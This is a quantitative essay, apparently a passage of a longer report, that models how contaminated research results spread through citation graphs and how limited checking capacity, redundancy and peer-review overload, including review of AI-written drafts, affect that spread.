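Conclusions from models with one input, such as the first version of the cumulative knowledge process, may therefore be too reassuring for research that combines several inputs. Brandenberger and colleagues note that a checker must decide which branch to follow first when a result has several inputs, whereas with one input the checker simply works back from parent to grandparent.

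The number of inputs also helps to explain why *The Certainty Bound* has a collapse threshold that depends on the quality of testing. Each follow-up in that model builds on one earlier finding, so the outcome depends on whether true or false lines of findings multiply faster. The condition ε × gL = 1 for a single input also comes from comparing how fast clean and contaminated lines multiply, and it too includes the error rate. One example in *The Certainty Bound* is candidate gene research, in which scientists pick a gene in advance and test whether it affects a trait. If a tenth of follow-ups to a true finding are true, and true hypotheses are seven times as likely as false ones to pass testing, the product is 0.7, which is below one, so findings become less reliable with each generation.

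### Why R and U differ in a growing field

R and U are equal only when output is steady, because R is counted forward from a contaminated result and U is counted back from a new one.

Suppose that each result, contaminated or sound, gains an average of 1.2 dependents, all exactly one year after it appears. If the field produces the same number of results every year, each new result has an average of 1.2 unvalidated inputs, so R and U are both 1.2. If output grows by 50% every year, R is still 1.2, but the links from last year's results are spread over 1.5 times as many new ones, so U is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. The number of contaminated results grows by 20% a year while output grows by 50%, so the contaminated share falls.

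In general, U is R with each dependent discounted by how much output has grown between the input and the dependent. If lags are exponentially distributed and reuse is even, U = R/(1 + gL). In the running example, R is 0.6 and U is 0.5. With a lag of five years, R is 1.5 and U is 1.

Output can stay constant even when g is 0.1, if old results go out of use as fast as new ones appear. A contaminated result then stops gaining dependents when someone exposes it or when it becomes obsolete. Obsolescence lowers R from 0.6 to 0.5, the same as U.

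Librarians deciding which journals to discard face a related problem. *Science of science* (2022) gives an example in which half of all citations go to works less than seven years old, and the literature grows by 5% a year. Half of a work's use is over after almost fourteen years, not seven, because much of the apparent preference for recent works comes from there being more of them.

Setting U to one gives the Euler–Lotka equation from population biology, with the growth rate of the literature in place of the growth rate of an outbreak. *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics* describes how epidemiologists use this equation to calculate a reproduction number from how fast cases increase. The answer depends on when the new cases occur as well as how many there are. If every lag is the same length, a contaminated result gains all its dependents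 fairly early, so they are less heavily discounted. In the running example, U then reaches one at a lag of just over four years rather than five.

The contaminated share also depends on how long others take to build on a result. *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics* gives a formula for intervals that follow a gamma distribution, which can be exponential or more regular. If the average interval between a result and its dependents is τ years, the contaminated share keeps rising when R exceeds (1 + gτ/a)^a, where a is higher for more regular intervals. With τ = 5 and g = 0.1, the critical R is 1.5 for exponential intervals (a = 1) and 1.6 for more regular ones with a = 4.

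### Building on recent work

Researchers may not draw evenly on the live literature. If the ages of their inputs follow an exponential distribution with an average of A years, then

F = L/(L + A).

A is 1/g when reuse is even. If researchers prefer recent work, A is lower and F is higher, whether or not the field is growing. Suppose a field has produced the same number of results every year for decades, and its researchers use inputs that are two years old on average. With a two-year lag, F is one half, so three inputs per result give a U of 1.5.

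Reference lists offer a way to test whether new work is equally likely to reuse any earlier result. *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (Ghaffari and Wilson, 2023) assumes that a new article has the same chance of citing any earlier article, regardless of age. Reference lists still lean towards recent articles under this assumption, because the number of articles published grows over time. For articles published in 2016, counting only references from 2006 onwards, the model predicts an average reference age of 5.4 years in chemistry (4.7 in a sample of 30 articles), 5.4 in mathematics (5.2 in a sample of the same size), 4.6 in economics (5.4) and 5.7 in oncology (4.8). The agreement is reasonable, but the test is not very demanding, because the cutoff excludes references much more than ten years old.

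Data for 1900–2004 contradict another of their predictions. If each article cites a fixed fraction of everything written before it, reference lists should lengthen exponentially whenever the literature grows exponentially. The contamination model avoids this problem because it keeps m fixed as the literature grows.

Trends in the age of cited work differ widely between fields. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, analysed about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields. Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of references fell from over 12 years to under 7 in AI papers, but rose from 14.9 years to 17.2 in the analysis of partial differential equations, a branch of mathematics. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) reports that papers on natural language processing cited increasingly old work from 1990 to 2014, then abruptly cited fewer old works from 2015. *Big Tech-Funded AI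 Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that citation ages in industry-funded AI papers fell between 2018 and 2022 and became concentrated near five years.

Nguyen and Eger attribute the decline to the speed at which AI fields produce new knowledge, and their figures support this. The annual number of papers on language processing rose about 32-fold over the nine years. If papers in a field growing that fast cited all of its earlier papers equally often, the average reference would be 2.6 years old, much younger than the actual 6.2. The comparison is crude, because these papers also cite other fields and some of the increase may come from more authors posting preprints. But growth alone could make references at least this young, even if researchers had no preference for recent work.

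F depends only on the ages, whatever the reason for them. The next table applies the running example's two-year lag and three inputs per result to average reference ages from several fields. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) surveys two of the areas in the table, evaluation metrics and reward models. Evaluation metrics measure the quality of an AI system's output, and reward models score outputs to train the system.

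| Field and year | Average age of references | F | U | Source of the age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial differential equations, 2022 | 17.2 years | 0.10 | 0.31 | Nguyen and Eger |
| Machine learning, 2022 | 7.6 years | 0.21 | 0.62 | Nguyen and Eger |
| Computer vision, 2022 | 5.9 years | 0.25 | 0.76 | Nguyen and Eger |
| Evaluation metrics, 2025 | 5.0 years | 0.29 | 0.86 | Gehrmann |
| Reward models, 2025 | 3.6 years | 0.36 | 1.07 | Gehrmann |

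The differences in U come entirely from the ages of the references, and are large enough to put research on reward models just above the threshold and mathematics far below it. That doesn't mean contamination is growing out of control there, since the lag and the number of inputs come from a hypothetical field, and researchers who reuse results quickly may also discover errors quickly.

A field may use more very recent work than the average age of its references suggests. If the ages of references in reward-model papers followed an exponential distribution with an average of 3.6 years, 43% of them would be under two years old. Gehrmann finds that 62% are. A few much older references raise the average. If every error took exactly two years to catch, F would be 62% and U nearly 1.9.

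The references that matter most to a paper are also younger than the rest, by 0.8 years on average in Nguyen and Eger's study. The study identified these influential references automatically, mainly by how often a paper mentions each one. In computer vision, they were 5.1 years old on average in 2022. Using that age instead of 5.9 raises U from 0.76 to 0.85. Influential references are probably closer than the full reference list to the inputs a paper's conclusions depend on.

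Papers also gather citations faster than they used to. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measures how long the most-cited fifth of papers in each field took to reach 100 citations. In computer vision, the average fell from 1,100 days to 400. If people take two years to catch an error in such a paper, they would once have caught it before the hundredth citation but would now catch it long after.

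Including an input that is too familiar for anyone to cite, such as a fifty-year-old result, raises m and lowers F but barely changes U, because people have had decades to find any error in it. An estimate of U therefore only needs to count the load-bearing inputs recent enough to contain errors that nobody has found yet.

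## Uneven reuse and independent support

The calculations so far treat all results alike. Every result has the same prospects of reuse, and one bad input is always enough to spoil it. In practice a few results attract much of the reuse, and many claims have more than one line of evidence behind them. Uneven reuse can make a field look safer than it is, while independent support can protect a field even if nobody checks anything. (Figures below that carry no source are own calculations.)

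### Thinning the citation graph

*Percolation theory* studies what happens to a network when links are removed at random. If each link has a fixed probability of being kept, the remaining links may connect a sizeable part of the network or only small fragments. In large random networks, the change from one to the other happens at a sharp threshold in that probability.

We can apply this to research by starting with the citation graph and keeping each citation with the probability that it is load-bearing. If the average paper has 30 citations and one in ten is load-bearing, three remain, which is m in the running example. Errors can spread only along these links. To allow for checking, we also delete the links to inputs in which people would already have caught any error. In the running example, that leaves one link in six, or one in 60 of the original citations, for an average of 0.5 per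 result, which is U.

If how often a result is reused is unrelated to how many inputs it has, the threshold is an average of one surviving link per result. To reach it, one citation in 30 would have to survive, twice the share in the running example.

### Which results get reused

Schwartz, Cohen and colleagues, in *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks*, derive the threshold for random networks whose links have a direction. Let j be the number of links into a node and k the number out of it, and let angle brackets stand for averages over all nodes. A giant connected part exists if the fraction of the network that remains is more than

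⟨k⟩/⟨jk⟩.

In a dependency graph, j is the number of inputs a result has and k is the number of results that build on it. The formula's inverse, ⟨jk⟩/⟨k⟩, is the average number of inputs per result, weighted by how many results build on each one. This weighted average determines whether errors spread, because errors stop at results that nobody reuses.

If j and k are unrelated, the weighted average equals the plain one and the threshold is 1/⟨k⟩. If results with many inputs also get more reuse, the weighted average is higher and contamination spreads more easily. Schwartz and colleagues found a large difference of this kind on the website of Notre Dame University, where pages averaged about 4.6 links in each direction. If incoming and outgoing links were unrelated, ⟨jk⟩ would be about 21, but it was about 200. A large connected part would therefore survive the random deletion of about 98%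 of the pages, compared with 78% if the links were unrelated.

The correlation can also be negative. In the seven-result graph, the average result has one input, but the reuse-weighted average is only four sevenths, because dataset A and method B supply four of the seven links and have no inputs. The newest results have inputs but no dependents yet, so a snapshot of a growing field exaggerates the effect. Much-used datasets and instruments may often rest on little recent work, whereas a popular synthesis of last year's findings rests on a lot of it.

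### Heavy-tailed reuse

Reuse is often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most results are reused little and a few get a very large share of the reuse. The usual model is a power law. *Stochastic processes on preferential attachment models* (Ray, 2024) gives a typical exponent between 2 and 3.

In such networks the epidemic threshold can vanish, so that even a barely contagious disease spreads. That finding first came from networks in which infection can travel either way along a link, so a hub catches the disease easily and also passes it on to many others. In research, errors pass only from a result to the work that builds on it, so heavy reuse makes an error in a result more damaging but no more likely.

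Schwartz and colleagues find that heavy tails remove the threshold only if the numbers of incoming and outgoing links are correlated. In *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks* (2011), the threshold is zero if every node has as many incoming links as outgoing ones and their number follows a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, but the ordinary threshold returns if the two numbers are independent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Directed extended-range percolation* (2026) for a more general model, inspired by quantum communication, in which a connection can pass through several unreliable nodes in a row.

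For the threshold to vanish in research, both reuse and the number of inputs per result would have to be very uneven. In the model of Schwartz and colleagues, if reuse follows a power law with exponent 3, the threshold vanishes only if the number of inputs also follows a power law, with an exponent of 3 or less. Some results would then depend on thousands of inputs. If no result depends on more than ten, the reuse-weighted average number of inputs can't exceed ten, however uneven the reuse.

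Heavy-tailed reuse can change the chance that a mistake has lasting effects even when it doesn't change the threshold. Suppose the running example has a lag of exactly five years, so that R is 1.5. With even reuse, 58% of mistakes start a line that survives forever. If a random tenth of results attract half of all reuse, the figure falls to 26% overall, with 86% for mistakes in the heavily reused results and 20% for mistakes in the rest. The surviving lines are bigger, and the contaminated share of the field grows as fast as before.

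### Graphs that only grow forward

These papers study random networks in which links can form loops. Above the threshold, such a network has a giant core whose members can all reach one another. A dependency graph has no loops and therefore no such core, so the formulas for the core's size don't apply to it. The threshold still applies, at least in simple cases.

Suppose nobody ever rejects a result, researchers choose inputs evenly from everything published, and one early result is wrong. While its descendants are rare, their number grows in proportion to nᵐ, where n is the number of results in the field and m is the average number of inputs that must be correct for a result to hold. Their share of the field shrinks if m is below one and grows if m is above one.

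Reuse can also be very uneven in growing graphs. In *How Robust Is Scale-Free Structure?*, Gong and Samorodnitsky (2026) study a model in which each new node links to one older node, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links it already has plus a constant. The number of links a node receives follows a power law, even though each new node makes only one. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues choose the parent of each new result in much the same way in the cumulative knowledge process.

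If every result has the same number of inputs, this rich-get-richer rule leaves the threshold at one but makes old errors fade more slowly. For example, suppose each result cites 30 others, has an average of half a load-bearing input, and starts with an attractiveness equivalent to 30 citations. As the field grows from a thousand results to a million, the share of results descended from an early mistake falls to about 18% of its former level, compared with 3% under even reuse.

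Removing links can make reuse less uneven. Gong and Samorodnitsky add an attacker who sometimes deletes a random link instead of letting the network grow. Heavily linked nodes lose the most links because they have the most. If the constant in the attachment rule is one, the power law disappears once the attacker succeeds in more than about 28% of steps. A literature in which people often withdraw their reliance on earlier work might therefore have fewer dominant results, although people don't delete citations in quite this way.

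### An average that looks safe

Suppose that 10% of a field's results receive half of all reuse, and that each of these rests on 2 unvalidated inputs on average. The other 90% rest on 0.5 each. The plain average is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65,

which looks comfortably below one. Weighted by reuse, it is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25,

so contamination runs away. If a small fraction x of the inputs in use is contaminated, new results in the first group inherit an error with probability 2x and the others with probability 0.5x. The next round of research takes half of its inputs from each group, so 1.25x of those inputs are contaminated. Whenever reuse is uneven, the U that matters is this *reuse-weighted U*.

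A random sample of new results would understate the contamination researchers encounter, because most of the sampled results would be ones few people use. Inherited errors affect 0.65x of new results but 1.25x of what the next round builds on, almost twice the share.

The example also suggests that checking does the most good when it targets the inputs of heavily reused results. Validating half of those results' unvalidated inputs takes 100 validations per 1,000 new results and lowers the reuse-weighted U to 0.75. Doing the same for all other results takes 225 validations and lowers it only to 1.125. However, it is hard to know in advance which new results will be heavily reused.

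There is good reason to think the danger is smaller than this, because people may find errors in popular results sooner. They do in the cumulative knowledge process, where a check can happen each time somebody builds on a result. Reuse does no harm after the point when an error would have been found, so the weights should count only reuse of results that are still unvalidated. In the example, contamination runs away only if the popular tenth receives more than a third of that early reuse. Popular results probably get more scrutiny, but a result can become popular faster than anyone can test it.

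Growth also depends on which results build on which. The figure of 1.25 assumes that both groups take half of their inputs from the popular results. If the popular results instead take 80% of their inputs from one another, with overall reuse unchanged, growth per round rises to 1.65. If they take none from one another, it falls to 0.92, which is too low for runaway growth. Each figure is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix showing how many unvalidated inputs each group takes from itself and from the other. *Generalized percolation in random directed networks* likewise derives its threshold from the largest eigenvalue of such matrices when linked nodes tend to be alike or unlike. A fast-moving area whose leading results all build on one another is therefore riskier than even its reuse-weighted average suggests.

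### When one bad input is not enough

The main objection to all these models is that sound results rarely depend on a single input. A biologist may have evidence from several experiments, and a theorem may have more than one proof. If so, a single wrong input doesn't make the result wrong.

Suppose that each result has three inputs and fails only if at least two of them are contaminated, or if it contains a mistake of its own. Suppose also that nobody ever checks anything. If h is the contaminated share and the inputs fail independently, then

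h = ε + (1 − ε)(3h² − 2h³),

where 3h² − 2h³ is the probability that two or three of the inputs are bad. One solution is h = 1. Dividing it out leaves

2h² − h + ε/(1 − ε) = 0.

At an error rate of 5%, the smaller solution is 6.0%, and a field that starts with no errors settles there. Hardly any errors are inherited. If one bad input were enough to make a result wrong, the same field would end up completely contaminated without checking.

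The contaminated share rises with the error rate, reaching 25% at ε = 1/9, or about 11%. Above that rate the quadratic has no real solution, and the only remaining steady state is total contamination. A small increase in the error rate across this threshold can therefore turn a field that would have stayed about three-quarters sound indefinitely into one where every result is eventually contaminated.

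*Bootstrap percolation on infinite trees and non-amenable groups* (Balogh, Peres and Pete, 2005) gives the same threshold for a different problem. Each site in an infinite branching tree starts occupied with some probability, and an empty site becomes occupied once at least two of its neighbours are. If every site branches into three others, the whole tree fills up when the initial probability is above 1/9. A site stays empty only if it belongs to an infinite subtree of empty sites, each with at least two empty branches. Similarly, a result is sound only if at least two of its inputs are sound, each of which has at least two sound inputs of its own, and so on. The thresholds in the second and third rows of the next table come from the paper's formulas.

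| Contaminated inputs that spoil a result | Error rate above which everything becomes contaminated | Long-run contaminated share at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0 | 100% |
| Any two of three | 11% | 6.0% |
| All three | 67% | 5.0% |

Adding inputs doesn't help if a result can still tolerate only one failure. If a result has ten inputs and fails when any two of them fail, their formula gives a threshold of 0.6%.

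A field just past the threshold can look healthy for a long time, because each new result shifts the overall share of contaminated results only a little, and the shifts get smaller as the literature grows. Briend and colleagues use the same kind of equation to follow the shares in their growing graph. If a field starts clean and grows by 10% a year with an error rate of 12%, half of its results become contaminated after about 260 years. At an error rate of 20%, this takes 54 years.

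Below the threshold, a field can still collapse if enough of its literature is already contaminated. At an error rate of 5%, the larger solution of the quadratic is 44%. If a wave of bad research pushed the contaminated share above that level, the share would keep rising after the wave had passed, because inherited errors and fresh mistakes together would make new results more contaminated, on average, than the existing literature.

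By the definition used so far, none of the three inputs is load-bearing, because the failure of any one alone would not invalidate the result. The objection therefore doesn't refute the earlier models, but it does mean m may be much smaller than the number of important references. In the running example, with its two-year lag, requiring two failures instead of one would lower the contaminated share of new results from 9.5% to 5.0%.

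However, the protection is fragile when nobody checks. If each result also has a fourth input that it can't do without, any error rate above zero eventually contaminates the whole field. For example, three independent analyses don't help if they all depend on the same calibration being right.

### Von Neumann's majority gates

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, used redundancy to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. He proposed running three copies of a network on the same information and feeding their outputs to a *majority gate*, which gives whichever answer at least two of its three inputs agree on. The gate itself malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, its output is wrong with probability

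ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Applying this repeatedly, von Neumann found that the error settles at a low level if ε is below 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or above, the error approaches one half, which makes the output no more reliable than a coin toss.

His threshold is about 17%, compared with 11% for research, because the equation for research has 1 − ε where his has 1 − 2ε. A malfunctioning gate gives the opposite of the majority answer, so it gives the right answer when the majority is wrong. In research, a new mistake in work based on two bad inputs almost never repairs it, and a conclusion that turned out to be true by luck would still be unsupported. Because two errors can cancel out in a circuit, its worst state is 50% wrong, while a literature can become 100% contaminated.

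The difference hardly matters at low error rates, because two errors rarely coincide. With ε at 5%, the gates settle at an error rate of 5.9% and the literature at 6.0%. With ε at 12%, the gates settle at about 20%, while the literature eventually becomes completely contaminated.

Von Neumann described the argument for the 1/6 threshold as heuristic. His rigorous construction worked only for error rates below 0.73%, and it roughly tripled the number of gates for every extra step in the longest chain of computation. Ten steps would multiply the gates by about 59,000, and he called the procedure impractical. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) reports a later proof by Hajek and Weller that three-input gates with an error rate of 1/6 or more cannot compute reliably if each gate's output feeds only one other gate. For majority votes among five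 inputs, the paper's formula gives a higher threshold, about 23%.

The threshold also holds in graphs that only grow forward. In the majority-vote model of Briend and colleagues, with three inputs per member, the two views settle at unequal shares if the misreading rate is below 1/6, and the original majority view is more likely to stay ahead. Between 1/6 and 1/3, the shares drift towards equal, but a slight surplus of one view still gives some indication of what the founders held. Above 1/3, the shares no longer give any indication of this. The relevant limit in research is still 1/9, because mistakes there don't cancel out.

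### Support that fails together

Von Neumann's formula requires the inputs to fail independently. He noted that if they don't, and each is wrong with probability at most η, the only general guarantee is that the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η. This limit is higher than η, so the guarantee weakens with every step, and a long computation may become worthless.

Wherever copies of one signal fed into several gates, von Neumann proposed shuffling the wires at random so that the inputs to the next gate would not be copies of one another. The research literature has no such shuffling, because researchers on one topic tend to use the same datasets, instruments and software, and often choose inputs that are closely related.

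Suppose that in half of all results in the two-of-three model, the three inputs are either all sound or all contaminated, perhaps because they come from the same dataset. In the other half, the inputs fail independently. With no checking and an error rate of 5%, the contaminated share settles at 15% instead of 6%, and the threshold for total contamination falls from an error rate of 1/9 to 1/17, or 5.9%. If the inputs fail together in more than 58% of results, an error rate of 5% is enough for total contamination.

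Contamination is correlated across a result's inputs when those inputs are more alike than random picks would be. Shared distant ancestors alone don't cause this. In a large field where researchers pick inputs at random, learning that one input is contaminated barely changes the probability that the next one is, if the overall share of contaminated results is already known.

A lack of independence between results can be hard to detect. The team that tested its ALVA-31 finding on PC-3 thought it had evidence from two cell lines, but they were the same line. Three laboratories that reach the same conclusion with the same faulty reagent are in a similar position, as are AI systems that tend to make the same mistakes.

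Inputs that always fail together therefore count as a single load-bearing input, however many references they account for. If every result rests on one such group, the field behaves like the single-input field described earlier. U stays below one with checking, but without it a 5% error rate eventually contaminates everything, even if three papers support each claim.

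## When checking capacity is limited

Until now the detection lag has been a given number. But how long an error stands depends partly on how much there is to check and how many people are free to check it. Suppose that every new result joins a queue for checking, that a check always reveals whether the result is contaminated, and that nobody finds errors in any other way. The lag is then the time a result spends in the queue. (Figures below that carry no source are own calculations, mostly from textbook queueing theory.)

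### A queue with capacity to spare

If utilisation (u, arrivals divided by checking capacity) is below one, the checkers keep up on average, and a queue forms only when arrivals bunch together or a check takes unusually long.

In the simplest queue, results arrive at random moments at a steady average rate, the checkers act as one and take results in order of arrival, and the length of a check follows an exponential distribution. The mean time from a result's arrival to the end of its check is then

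1/(capacity − arrivals).

With 100 arrivals a year and capacity for 125 checks, this is 1/25 of a year, or about two weeks.

*Little's law* gives the size of the backlog. In any queue that has reached a steady state, the average number of items equals the arrival rate times the average time each item spends there. If 100 results arrive each year and each spends an average of two weeks in the queue, the backlog is about four results. The law also gives the delay when the backlog is known. If a field has 300 results in the queue and completes 100 checks a year, the delay is about three years.

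The table applies both formulas to the running example, in which 1,000 results are in use and 100 new ones replace 100 obsolete ones each year. Times in this queue are exponentially distributed, so U is again m × gL/(1 + gL).

| Checks possible per year | Utilisation, u | Mean time in the queue | Backlog | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.80 | 2 weeks | 4 | 0.01 |
| 105 | 0.95 | 10 weeks | 20 | 0.06 |
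| 101 | 0.99 | 1 year | 100 | 0.27 |
| 100.5 | 0.995 | 2 years | 200 | 0.50 |
| 100.2 | 0.998 | 5 years | 500 | 1.00 |

U stays near zero until almost no spare capacity is left, and reaches one only when spare capacity falls to 0.2% of arrivals. No real field could hold its capacity that close to arrivals, and a queue so near capacity would take centuries to settle at its average. A lag of several years therefore probably means that results arrive faster than people can check them, or that nobody is checking, rather than that checkers are busy but keeping up.

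Validation can also lag because each check is slow. The simplest queue model treats all checkers as one fast checker, so it leaves out how long each check takes when many people work in parallel. If replicating an experiment takes a year, the lag is at least a year even when half the checkers are idle.

Uneven checks also lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which gives the mean wait before a check begins as

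u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × the average length of a check.

Here c² is the variance of the time a check takes divided by the square of its average. It is zero if all checks take equally long, one in the simplest queue, and can be much higher if a few checks take weeks and the rest take an hour.

### When output exceeds capacity

If u is above one, the queue never settles. Each year adds (arrivals − capacity) results to the backlog. A result that arrives t years after the overload began therefore has (arrivals − capacity) × t others ahead of it, and clearing them takes

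(u − 1) × t years.

If arrivals exceed capacity by half, the wait is five years after a decade and ten years after two.

In a field of constant size, any lasting overload eventually pushes U above one if people check the oldest results first. With three inputs per result, this takes about 12 years at u = 1.5 and about 45 years at u = 1.1. The checkers are then working on ever older results, many no longer in use, while the new results that people are building on wait at the back of the queue.

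If output and capacity both grow by 10% a year, the wait levels off at ln(u)/0.1 years, because the backlog from earlier years is small compared with current capacity. When u is 1.5, the wait levels off at about four years.

### Checking at random

Overloaded checkers could instead give up on clearing the queue. Suppose they pick new results at random, check them perfectly and at once, and never reach the rest. They check a share 1/u of all results, so the share of inputs that nobody has checked is

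F = 1 − 1/u,

whatever the age of the inputs. Contamination runs away when m × F exceeds one, which happens when

u > m/(m − 1).

With three inputs per result, the threshold is 1.5, meaning that output exceeds capacity by half. The threshold is 2 with two inputs and 1.11 with ten. With one input there is no threshold, since U can't exceed one. Checking the newest result first has much the same effect, because newer results keep going ahead of those still unchecked, and the chance that a result is ever checked is again 1/u.

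The threshold of 1.5 describes how a trace of contamination spreads in an otherwise clean field. With a steady supply of fresh mistakes, the field fails earlier. Checkers remove the contaminated results they reach, so a share Fh of new results stays in use despite being contaminated, along with the share 1 − h that is clean. In the long run,

c = Fh/(1 − h + Fh) and h = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − c)^m,

where c and h are the contaminated shares of live and new results. At an error rate of 5%, h settles at 13% when u is 1.25 and at 30% when u is 1.33. Just above 1.33 the equations have no solution except total contamination, so that is where the field ends up. The jump is so abrupt because nobody ever catches the results that escape checking, and they go on spoiling new work indefinitely.

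With u at 1.5 and a growth rate of 0.1, more than 80 years pass before half of a clean field's new results are contaminated.

### Checking what people are about to use

Many results don't need checking because nobody builds on them. In the running example, if people use results at random until they become obsolete, one result in four never becomes an input that later work depends on. Checkers who wait until somebody is about to use a result therefore have to check only three quarters of the results. They can validate every input as long as u is at most 1.33, which is also the level at which random checking lets the whole field become contaminated.

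Above that level they miss some inputs, and U becomes m − (m + 1)/u. U reaches one at u = 2. The table compares the three policies in a field of constant size.

| Utilisation, u | U, oldest first, after 30 years | U, at random | U, just before reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.59 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

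The last policy is even more attractive when reuse is uneven. If a tenth of results account for half of all reuse, about a third of results never need a check.

The policy's drawback is that researchers must say which inputs their conclusions depend on and wait for a check before they build. If checks take months, they will be tempted to go ahead without one. The people who build on a result could check it themselves, as they often do in the cumulative knowledge process. In that model, checking capacity grows with output because every new result adds a possible checker.

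Four theoretical papers from 2026, including *Queue & AI*, also assume that checking capacity is limited, but none follows an error into later results that build on it. In *Queue & AI*, errors return only as extra work for the team that let them through. The other three consider only individual papers or submissions. These models are useful here mainly because they describe how overload can change the error rate, checking capacity and the choice of what to check, which the calculations above hold fixed.

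### Errors that return as work

Rechecking failed work can overload a queue that would otherwise be manageable. If a tenth of checked results come back for another check each time, each result needs 1.11 checks on average, which brings a field with u at 0.9 to full capacity.

Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that either does tasks by hand or reviews drafts written by AI. Some errors escape review and return later as *rework*. In their main example, a task done by hand takes about an hour, with little variation. An AI draft takes half an hour to review, but 15% of drafts return and then take well over two hours each. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, while the squared coefficient of variation (c²) rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

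AI can lengthen the average wait even though it shortens the average task. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the team with AI. The nine extra minutes of waiting cancel the nine minutes saved on the average task. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the manual team is then so close to overload that the time saved on the average task matters more than the added variation.

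The model also includes a reviewer who decides which drafts to check. A check is worthwhile only if the estimated chance of an error exceeds

θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everyone waiting, κ measures how quickly review finds errors, and K is the loss if one escapes. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts and spends less time on each. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. Drafts with nearly a one in three chance of error then pass unchecked. The reviewer is acting sensibly given the queue, but scrutiny falls just as errors become more frequent.

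In this model, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review and expected rework together take less human time than doing the task by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that this test is misleading if the errors that review misses harm customers or other teams. In research, much of the harm falls on whoever builds on the faulty result, so a laboratory or journal that measures only its own workload will underestimate it.

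### What overload does to authors

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines *verification pressure*, Λ, as the number of claims per year times the effective effort of checking one, divided by the community's capacity for checking. The effective effort is the effort a check takes divided by how decisive its evidence is, so a quick but inconclusive check may relieve little pressure. The paper assumes that reviewers properly verify a share q = min(1, 1/Λ) of papers. When Λ is above 1, the unverified share is therefore 1 − 1/Λ, the same formula as under random checking, with Λ in place of u.

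Reviewers judge the remaining papers by appearances, such as small benchmark gains or technical-looking prose. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

1/√(1 + (1 − q)² × r),

where r compares the variance of the errors in these superficial judgements with the variance in true value. At Λ = 2 and r = 5, the correlation is 0.67. This is somewhat too generous. The formula gives every paper a blend of the two kinds of score, whereas the stated assumption is that reviewers verify some papers fully and others not at all. In that case (1 − q)² should be 1 − q, and the correlation is 0.53.

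Authors in the model divide their effort between being right and looking right. As q falls, looking right becomes more rewarding, and past a certain point authors put all their effort into it. That point doesn't depend on r, so a venue whose scores still track quality well may already have passed it. You et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable if claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially while capacity stays fixed. This conclusion depends on their assumption about rewards. If the first bit of effort spent on being right is valuable enough, authors always put in some.

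In the contamination models, overload would raise the error rate ε as well as F. Random checking fails completely at a utilisation of 1.33 when ε is 5%, and at 1.28 when ε is 10%. Raising ε has a larger effect at lower utilisation, where h rises roughly in proportion to ε.

### When cheaper research reduces what reviewers can verify

Checking capacity may also respond to the work submitted. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models researchers who know how good their work is, an editor who doesn't, and reviewers who volunteer their time. The editor sees only how ambitious a submission is, which Achim calls its scope, and decides how closely reviewers should examine it. Ambitious work is harder to produce, especially for weaker researchers, so scope helps the editor direct reviewers' attention to the strongest work.

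AI makes ambitious-looking work easier for everyone to produce, so weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones. The editor can demand even broader submissions from the stronger researchers, which take longer to review, or treat strong and weak work more alike, which shifts more of the reviewers' time to weak work. Reviewers offer fewer hours when they expect to accomplish less per hour.

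Achim proves that when the editor cannot observe quality directly and research is already easy enough to produce, making it easier never raises the amount of verified knowledge or the time reviewers supply, and may lower both. The theorem does not determine the direction of the effect before that point. Past it, the decline can stop once the editor treats all submissions alike, but it continues indefinitely if, roughly, examining a broad project less deeply saves reviewers more time when the research is strong than when it is weak. If the editor can observe quality directly, making research easier to produce never lowers either amount and may raise both.

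Utilisation can rise in this model because reviewers withdraw time, which shrinks its denominator. The number of researchers is fixed, so the harm does not come from a flood of papers. The withdrawal also magnifies the original loss. For example, if 1% more reviewer time yields 0.5% more verified knowledge, and the marginal cost of reviewers' time rises in proportion to the hours they give, then by Achim's formula the total loss is a third larger than with fixed hours.

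The result depends on AI reducing the resources needed to produce research but not those needed to review it. If better tools reduce the time a check takes, or editors get better information about quality before review, verified knowledge and reviewer time both hold steady or rise. Fees that increase with scope can also deter imitation. Even when verified knowledge falls, society may still benefit overall because research takes fewer resources to produce.

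### Compound growth

Every threshold so far treats u as constant, but output may grow faster than capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) studies institutions that must review whatever the public submits, such as patent offices, courts and journals. The load is the number of submissions times the reviewer time each one needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there is at the start.

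Extra capacity delays overload less than it might seem to. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps much more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload.

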